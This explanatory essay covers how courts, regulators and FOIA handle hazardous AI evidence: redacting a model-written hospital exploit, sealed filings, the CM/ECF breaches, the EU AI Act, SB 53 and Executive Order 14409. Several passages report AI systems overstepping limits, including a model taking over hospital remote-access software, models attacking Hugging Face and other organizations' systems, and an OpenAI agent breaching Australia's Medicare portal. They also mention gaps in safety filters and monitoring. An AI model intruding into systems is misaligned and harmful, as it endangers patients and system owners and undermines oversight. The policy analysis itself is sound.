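> Before release, the developer's engineers had the same version of the model attack the remote-access software that the hospital used. The model found a flaw and wrote a program to exploit it (sealed annex, item 1). It took control of the server in 47 minutes and succeeded in eight of ten such tests. I ran the program five times on an isolated copy of the software, and it worked every time. The developer's safety team received the results on March 3.

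| Detail | Public version | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product name and version | Removed | They tell an attacker where to look |
| Login page and long session names | Removed | They are the method |
| "40-line program" | Shortened to "program" | The length suggests that the exploit is easy to rewrite |
| "Without a password" | Removed | It points to the code that runs before anyone logs in |
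| Date of the test | "Before release" | A reader could compare it with the maker's list of fixes |
| Success rate, time taken and the expert's own check | Kept | They are the basis of the finding |
| March 3 | Kept | It shows when the developer knew |

Readers of the rewritten paragraph can still learn what the model did, how reliably it did it, how the expert checked and when the company found out. The hardest choice is whether to remove the detail that the model did not use a password. If the developer argues that the hospital's weak passwords let the attackers in, the public will need that detail, and the judge may have to restore it. By then most users may have installed the fix.

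Removing the product's name will achieve little if the hospital named it in the complaint that began the lawsuit. Lawyers should therefore keep one list of removed details from the first day and check every filing, slide and transcript against it. If an expert's report leaves out the login page but a lawyer mentions it in a footnote three months later, a reader can combine the two.

The expert should write the public version as a new document, since editing the original can leave traces of what was removed. A PDF stores text separately from the shapes on top of it, so a black box may hide a sentence on the screen but leave it in the file, where anyone can copy it and paste it elsewhere. In January 2019, reporters recovered the hidden text this way from a filing by lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman. They learned that prosecutors had accused him of lying about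 sharing polling data with a Russian associate.

Text blacked out in court filings can sometimes still be read. In 2011 the researcher Timothy Lee ran software over 1.8 million documents from the federal courts' filing system and found about 2,000 with black boxes. He confirmed that 194 of them, nearly one in ten, still had readable text under the boxes. Most of those 194 came from commercial lawsuits in which companies had tried to hide trade secrets.

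Anyone who has to redact an existing file should delete the words, put a marker of standard length in their place, and save the result as a new image without comments or earlier versions. The standard length matters because the exact width of a gap can help a reader guess a short word. Before the document is filed, a colleague who has not seen the original should try to recover the deleted text by searching the file and copying from it.

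### How the DVD industry filed its own secret

The DVD Copy Control Association licensed the system that scrambled films on DVDs. In late 1999 it sued in a California state court to stop websites from posting DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the films. *DVD lawyers make "trade secret" public* (McCullagh, 2000) reported that the association then included its "trade secret" source code in court papers and forgot to ask the judge to seal them.

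The document was dated January 13, 2000. For about two weeks, anyone could legally get it at the courthouse, according to a news report reprinted by Widescreen Review (2000). During that time, on January 21, Judge William Elfving ordered the defendants to stop disclosing the code. On January 26, he agreed to keep the association's document confidential, but the owner of one website said more than 21,000 people had already downloaded it.

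The mistake may not have changed much, because DeCSS had been online since October. The association's lead lawyer dismissed the sealing order as a non-event. According to a brief for one defendant, posted by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2001), the association listed 72 websites with the code and declined to check thousands more. *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (Eaton-Salners, 2004) describes how the association tried to drop the case in January 2004. An appeals court ruled anyway, rejecting the assumption that the code was a trade secret and finding the order against posting it unjustified.

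Accidentally filing an exploit would be worse if nobody had leaked it, because the filing would make it public for the first time. Boston's transit authority came close to this in 2008. It sued three MIT students to stop a conference talk about weaknesses in its fare cards, and included their confidential report on the weaknesses in its public filing. Lawyers can guard against this by getting permission to seal an exhibit before they file it, and by having someone other than its author check what they are about to submit.

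### The breaches of the federal filing system

A properly sealed document can still be exposed if the court doesn't store it securely. Federal courts store most filings in an electronic system called CM/ECF. In January 2021, after hackers had compromised SolarWinds software, the judiciary announced that weaknesses in CM/ECF had apparently exposed sealed filings. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021) set out a new procedure for "highly sensitive documents". Lawyers would bring these to the court on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and the court would keep them on a stand-alone computer.

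In August 2025, the judiciary disclosed new attacks in *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary's Case Management System* (U.S. Courts, 2025). Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) said that a foreign adversary had used weaknesses related to the earlier breach to target sealed documents in espionage and other sensitive cases. The New York Times reported that Russia was at least partly responsible. If the developer had filed an exploit under seal in CM/ECF during those years, it would have had to assume that a foreign government might have read it.

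At least 14 courts tightened their procedures in 2025, and the federal court for eastern Virginia began requiring every sealed document to be filed on paper. In September the judiciary introduced a less drastic arrangement, under which lawyers could again upload ordinary sealed documents but nobody could open them through the online system (Bloomberg Law, *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack*, 2025).

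Highly sensitive documents still stay out of CM/ECF, so the hospital and the developer should ask for that treatment. The outcome may depend on the court. The Western District of Wisconsin's *Regarding the Filing, Service, and Management of Highly Sensitive Documents* (2025) includes anything whose release would put someone in extreme danger or do serious financial harm. A working exploit for hospital software should qualify. Chicago IP Litigation's *Northern District of Illinois Sets Highly Sensitive Document Rules* (2021) describes a narrower order that covered threats to human life but excluded commercial and proprietary information and most sealed civil filings. Under that order, the danger to patients would have been a stronger argument for the developer than its trade secrets.

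The Central District of Illinois' *Procedures for the Filing, Service, and Management of Highly Sensitive Documents* (2025) are particularly well suited to protecting an exploit. A lawyer asks for a hearing without revealing what kind of document is involved, so the request doesn't draw attackers' attention to it. If the document could create an exceptional risk to public safety, the lawyer should file it on paper. Any later filing that quotes it needs a redacted public version, and if the judge's own order contains the sensitive details, the clerk keeps the order on a computer with no network connection. This secrecy also makes the request harder for a newspaper to oppose, because the newspaper doesn't know what the request concerns.

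These precautions take time and money. The Central District of Illinois' *Procedures for Access and Management of Sealed Documents* (2025) requires a lawyer who needs another copy of a sealed filing to request it on paper and pay the copying fee. *Cyberattacks on U.S. Courts System Affect White-Collar Criminal Clients* (Black, Campisi and Aquino, 2025) quotes a defense lawyer who says that filing in person has raised the cost of his criminal practice. These burdens will be harder on an accused person with little money than on a developer.

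The rules also do little to protect copies outside the courthouse. Lawyers must now send sealed documents to each other by private arrangement or on paper, according to Mayer Brown's *'More Rules and Hurdles'* (2025). If two firms agree to use an ordinary file-sharing site, the exploit may be less safe there than it was in CM/ECF. The judge should require the firms either to deliver it by hand or to leave it in the inspection room and have the expert's report cite it by page number.

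The federal judiciary's new procedures would not have applied to the DVD case, because state courts set their own rules. Even some federal courts were slow to restrict online access. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Virginia did so only in April 2026, in its *Entry of Standing Order 26-2* (2026). Bankruptcy courts could matter a good deal for AI evidence, because a failed developer's models and test records might pass through one.

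The judiciary is replacing CM/ECF. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026) puts the cost at $700 million to $800 million. The judiciary planned to start moving documents, especially sensitive ones, to secure cloud storage in 2026, and to have the systems for all civil and criminal cases there by the end of 2027. This should be safer than the old system, but hackers abroad can still attack cloud storage, whereas they can't reach 14 pages in a locked cabinet. A judge should probably keep a working exploit in the cabinet until the flaw it uses is fixed.

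## Filing with regulators and answering public-records requests

A developer may have to give a regulator evidence about its models even if nobody has sued it. Investigators' subpoenas usually concern one incident, but a standing duty to file applies to every new frontier model, so an agency gradually collects reports from all the leading companies. Officials can use these reports to compare models, but a thief could also use them to decide which model to target.

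### What developers file under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this group. These developers must test for "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

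The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that specifies documents for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the act in another way. A signatory sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases one of these models. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the scores for themselves.

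These samples could be hazardous. In the hospital's case, eight of the developer's 200 hacking tests produced a working exploit, and all eight were on remote-access software. If the developer counted all 200 tests as one evaluation, five random samples would include a working exploit about 19% of the time. If it counted the ten remote-access tests as a separate evaluation, any five samples from it would include at least three working exploits.

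The AI Office's copy must be complete, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove. The public gets at most a summary, which the developer has to publish only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Under Article 78, officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article protects public and national security as well as trade secrets, so it covers the danger to other hospitals, which many court protective orders do not address. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents under a 2001 regulation, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect public security, commercial interests or an investigation.

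Article 78 has no procedure for a leak and does not require the AI Office to warn the developer or the makers of any software whose flaws appear in the file. It also does not restrict what the developer does with its own copy. The hospital could therefore ask for the model report in an American lawsuit, and the developer would have trouble arguing that European law forbids it to comply.

### How the Commission has used its powers

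The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 91, it can request documents. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets it examine the model itself, through an API or by looking at the source code, and appoint independent experts to do this.

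The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that there were more than 30 recipients and that the Commission did not publish a full list.

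In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission has also asked about particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews story, describes questions about the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that got into three outside organizations' systems. The AI Office sent the questions after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Full answers could include hazardous transcripts, but officials could learn a good deal about monitoring without them.

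*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The Commission can answer that, under its 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, but those guidelines do not bind a court. It has a better argument that the act covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and is available to customers. A developer could still resist by arguing that the most alarming evidence comes from tests on models it had not yet sold.

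By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a developer under these rules. Outsiders cannot yet tell how well Article 78 protects a file of working exploits.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

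The state therefore does not routinely receive transcripts or full test reports. Its files are less dangerous than the AI Office's as a result, but also less useful for checking a developer's account. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so an attack on a single hospital might not count.

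A developer may redact its published documents as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If the developer wrote that it had removed "the results of tests on remote-access software", the hospital's lawyers would know what to request. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer cannot use redaction to make a model look safer than its tests suggest.

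California's public-records law exempts the reports that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The office can forward them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the danger of doing so. The law gives the office no power to control what recipients do with the reports. Federal law determines whether the public can see a copy held by a federal agency.

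New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in its deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which is 72 hours. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York's open-records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records that could endanger someone's life or safety.

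| | EU act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the regulator receives | A full model report, documentation on request, and incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Incident reports |
| What the developer may leave out of public versions | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as in California |
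| Who keeps the full test records | The developer, for at least ten years; the AI Office has the full model report | The developer, for at least five years if it redacts them | The developer |
| Deadline for a first incident report | From two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| If someone steals the weights | The developer reports it within five days | The developer must report it if someone is hurt | The developer must report it if it counts as a critical safety incident |

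California's rule on stolen weights is weak because it requires a report only after someone is hurt. By then, the thief may have passed the weights to others, and hospitals and software companies will have lost time they could have used to prepare. The EU's five-day deadline is much better, though only companies that signed the Code have agreed to it.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

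Even if the agent did little damage, the delay was dangerous. For about three months, Australian officials could not look for the weakness the agent had used, and someone with worse intentions could also have found it. Many organizations delete access logs after a few weeks or months, so a late report can also make it impossible to check what an agent copied. The government then has to rely on the developer's account.

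Probably none of these laws would have solved the problem. They require reports to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, not to the owner of the system in Australia. A breach with minor effects might fall outside their definitions of a serious incident. The reporting period generally starts only when the developer learns what happened, so a company that doesn't watch its agents closely can meet the deadline and still report months after the incident.

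A better rule would require the developer to tell the system's owner within a day or two, even if it does not yet know how the agent got in. This first notice could leave out hazardous details and give only the time of the breach, the accounts and internet addresses the agent used, and a contact number. The developer could then explain the method through a secure channel and tell no one else until the owner had fixed the weakness.

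### Executive Order 14409

The US government asks developers for evidence mainly through a voluntary program. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

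A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against dishonest insiders, and it expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. According to an analysis on Mondaq, officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, and companies may feel they have little choice about taking part. The export directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models ten days after the order probably reinforced that feeling.

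Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a leak could spoil the test and might expose working exploits. The government owns the benchmark, so it can classify the test without claiming control over a company's research.

But the program puts evidence about many companies' models in one place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this concentration of sensitive data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It adds that companies may face more probing questions about their training data and safety test results. Anything they submit in reply may also become a federal record that the public can request.

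### When an agency can withhold the file

Five of FOIA's nine exemptions are likely to matter for evidence of dangerous AI capabilities. The table shows how they apply to a transcript of a working exploit that a developer has sent to a federal agency.

| Exemption | What it covers | Would it protect the transcript? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Properly classified information | Only if the government can lawfully classify the transcript and has done so |
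| 3 | Information that another statute protects | If a statute covers it, as the FTC Act does for material the FTC compels in an investigation |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government | Probably, if the developer keeps the transcript private |
| 5 | Internal government documents covered by a legal privilege | No, though it could protect the agency's draft analysis |
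| 7(F) | Law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or physical safety | Yes, if the agency compiled it for law enforcement |

Exemption 4 will often be the easiest to use. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The developer doesn't have to prove that disclosure would badly hurt its competitive position. Before releasing such material, an agency normally has to notify the developer, which can object and then sue to block the release.

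Exemption 4's weakness is that it depends on how the company treats the information, not on what a criminal could do with it. If the developer described the exploit at a conference, the exemption would probably no longer protect that description, even if thousands of hospitals had not fixed the flaw.

Exemption 7(F) protects outsiders because it covers danger to "any individual". In *PEER v. U.S. Section, International Boundary and Water Commission* (2014), a federal appeals court let an agency withhold maps of the areas that would flood if certain dams failed, since an attacker could use them to choose a target. But the exemption covers only records compiled for law-enforcement purposes. An FBI file on the hospital attack would qualify, while a routine test report held by a standards agency might not.

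Exemption 3 could fill that gap if Congress passed a suitable statute, but Congress has not passed one that covers evidence of dangerous AI capabilities in general. The Department of Justice lists the laws that courts have accepted under this exemption and marks those on which courts disagree.

A requester can challenge an agency's decision to withhold a record in court. According to a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the judge considers the question afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and makes the agency justify the withholding. FOIA also requires the agency to release any part of the record it can reasonably separate from the rest. A table of test scores therefore does not become exempt just because it is attached to a hazardous transcript.

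### *Milner v. Department of the Navy*

The Navy stores explosives on Indian Island in Puget Sound, Washington. Glen Milner, who lived nearby, wanted to know how far the damage from an explosion there could reach. He filed FOIA requests for the data the Navy uses to decide how far apart to store explosives, and for maps based on that data. The Navy refused because the information could help someone plan an attack on the base and the surrounding community.

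The Navy relied on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". For about 30 years, some courts had read those words to let agencies withhold internal documents that could help people break the law. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected that reading, eight to one. Justice Kagan wrote that the exemption covers matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, which do not include explosives data. Justice Breyer dissented, mainly because agencies and courts had relied on the broader reading for so long.

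The Court accepted that the Navy had a serious security concern. Kagan pointed out that the government could classify the data, use a statute under Exemption 3, or argue that Exemption 7 applied. Justice Alito wrote separately that Exemption 7(F) might well apply, because preventing crime is part of law enforcement. Within a year, Congress passed a law letting the Defense Department withhold certain critical-infrastructure information, including explosives safety data, if the need for secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

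After *Milner*, an agency cannot withhold the hospital transcript just because it is dangerous. Someone must find an exemption that covers it, preferably before the first request arrives. As with Bayer's chemical tank, the data in *Milner* might have helped an attacker but also mattered to neighbors.

### *Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director*

Officials finished the voluntary framework for Executive Order 14409 in early August 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would show it only to participating companies. One official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

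Some details of the framework have leaked. According to press reports cited in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), it covers only closed models that could threaten national security, and does not clearly define which models those are. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. These precautions are sensible, and disclosing them would do little to help someone steal the model.

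The nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests for the framework to four agencies on August 7. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House. It replied that it had "limited resources" and would need more than 20 days. That was plausible, since its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests. Across the government, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports, federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025 and had their largest backlog ever.

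Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order a faster search. It argued that delay would make the records useless, because companies release new frontier models every few weeks or months and each one might be reviewed under rules that outsiders could not examine. Congress also had to decide whether to renew a cybersecurity law that part of the government's AI program depended on. In its complaint, Protect Democracy said it wanted the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of participants and the rules for choosing them, but not classified benchmarks or the threshold for covering a model.

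The government replied on October 30 that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September. The reply included a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and explains why. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

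| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one letter telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it cannot separate even one page for release. Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

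The government has a fairly good case for withholding the emails. The lists of partners in them came from the labs' confidential customer lists, which Exemption 4 could protect. Publishing the names would also tell thieves which organizations can already use a powerful unreleased model, and some of those organizations probably have weaker security than the lab. The draft order is an even more typical candidate for Exemption 5, which protects advice that officials exchange before making a decision.

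The claims about the framework look much weaker. Exemption 1 requires proper classification, and Executive Order 14409 calls for classifying the benchmark, not the framework. Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone asks for it, but a senior official must then take part in or direct the decision, document by document. The phrase "grave damage" also matches none of the three levels of harm in the main order on classification (damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage).

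For Exemption 3, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects warnings about cyber threats and defensive measures that companies share with the government. Rules that officials wrote for companies do not obviously qualify, although parts might repeat what the companies had shared. Exemption 5 covers documents that stay within the government, but officials showed this document to AI companies. It also seems to be a finished policy, which the privilege for internal deliberations generally does not protect.

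In The Daily Signal's article, the critic Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Hiding how it works may even reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer for a review they know little about.

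No ruling on the exemptions had become public by early December. FOIA lets a judge read withheld records in private, and reading seven pages would take less than an hour. If one paragraph explains how to get around the review site's security, the judge can let the government black it out and order the release of the rest.

### Writing the full report and its public version together

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by writing the full report and the public version at the same time. If staff write only the full report, somebody, perhaps a FOIA officer who can't tell which command is dangerous, will later have to redact it under a deadline. That officer may withhold the whole document to be safe, or release a dangerous detail that looks harmless.

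As in a court judgment with a sealed annex, the findings and reasoning belong in the main text and the hazardous details in numbered annex items. This is how the hospital's developer might divide its report:

| Part of the report | Main text, for the regulator and the public | Annex, for the regulator only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | The model broke into remote-access software in eight of ten tests | The software's name and version |
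| How hard the testers tried | They gave the model standard hacking tools and up to two hours per test | The prompts and settings that worked best |
| Evidence | Two specialists repeated the attack | The commands and the full transcripts |
| Weakness in a safeguard | One filter missed some harmful requests, and the developer plans to fix it by June | The requests that got past the filter |
| Limits of the tests | Nobody was defending the network | Nothing |

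Each annex item needs its own label with the legal ground for withholding it, the name of the person who made that decision, and a review date. The label should use the wording of the applicable law. In a filing with a federal agency, for example, the company might write that it customarily keeps the item private and is supplying it in confidence. A general stamp on every page is less helpful because the agency can't use it to tell trade secrets from routine information.

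As with court filings, the developer should use one list of removed details for every regulator. If its California report names the kind of software but leaves out the date of the test, and its European summary gives the date but leaves out the kind of software, a reader who combines them might guess which product the model attacked. Someone who has seen neither annex should read all the public versions together, along with the developer's system card, before any of them is published.

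The public version must also lead readers to the same conclusion as the full one. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker after reading examples that the company had left out of its public risk report. If the annex would change a reasonable reader's mind about the risk, the main text should describe the relevant findings in general terms, for example by stating that the developer found a serious weakness in its monitoring and has not fixed it yet.

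Finally, the agency may not need its own copy of the annex. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that research data held by a private organization were not agency records under FOIA, even though the government had funded the study and had a right to obtain the data. Officials could therefore read the transcripts at the developer's office and take away only notes that omit the commands, leaving no federal copy of the annex that someone could request or steal.

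The drawback is that officials who want to check something a year later have to return to the developer and trust that it has changed nothing. They can reduce this risk by recording a cryptographic hash of the annex on their first visit, requiring the developer to keep the original for a fixed number of years, and taking a copy if the company looks likely to fail. An agency investigating the developer for misconduct should probably take a copy from the start, because a company under investigation has a reason to get rid of the file.
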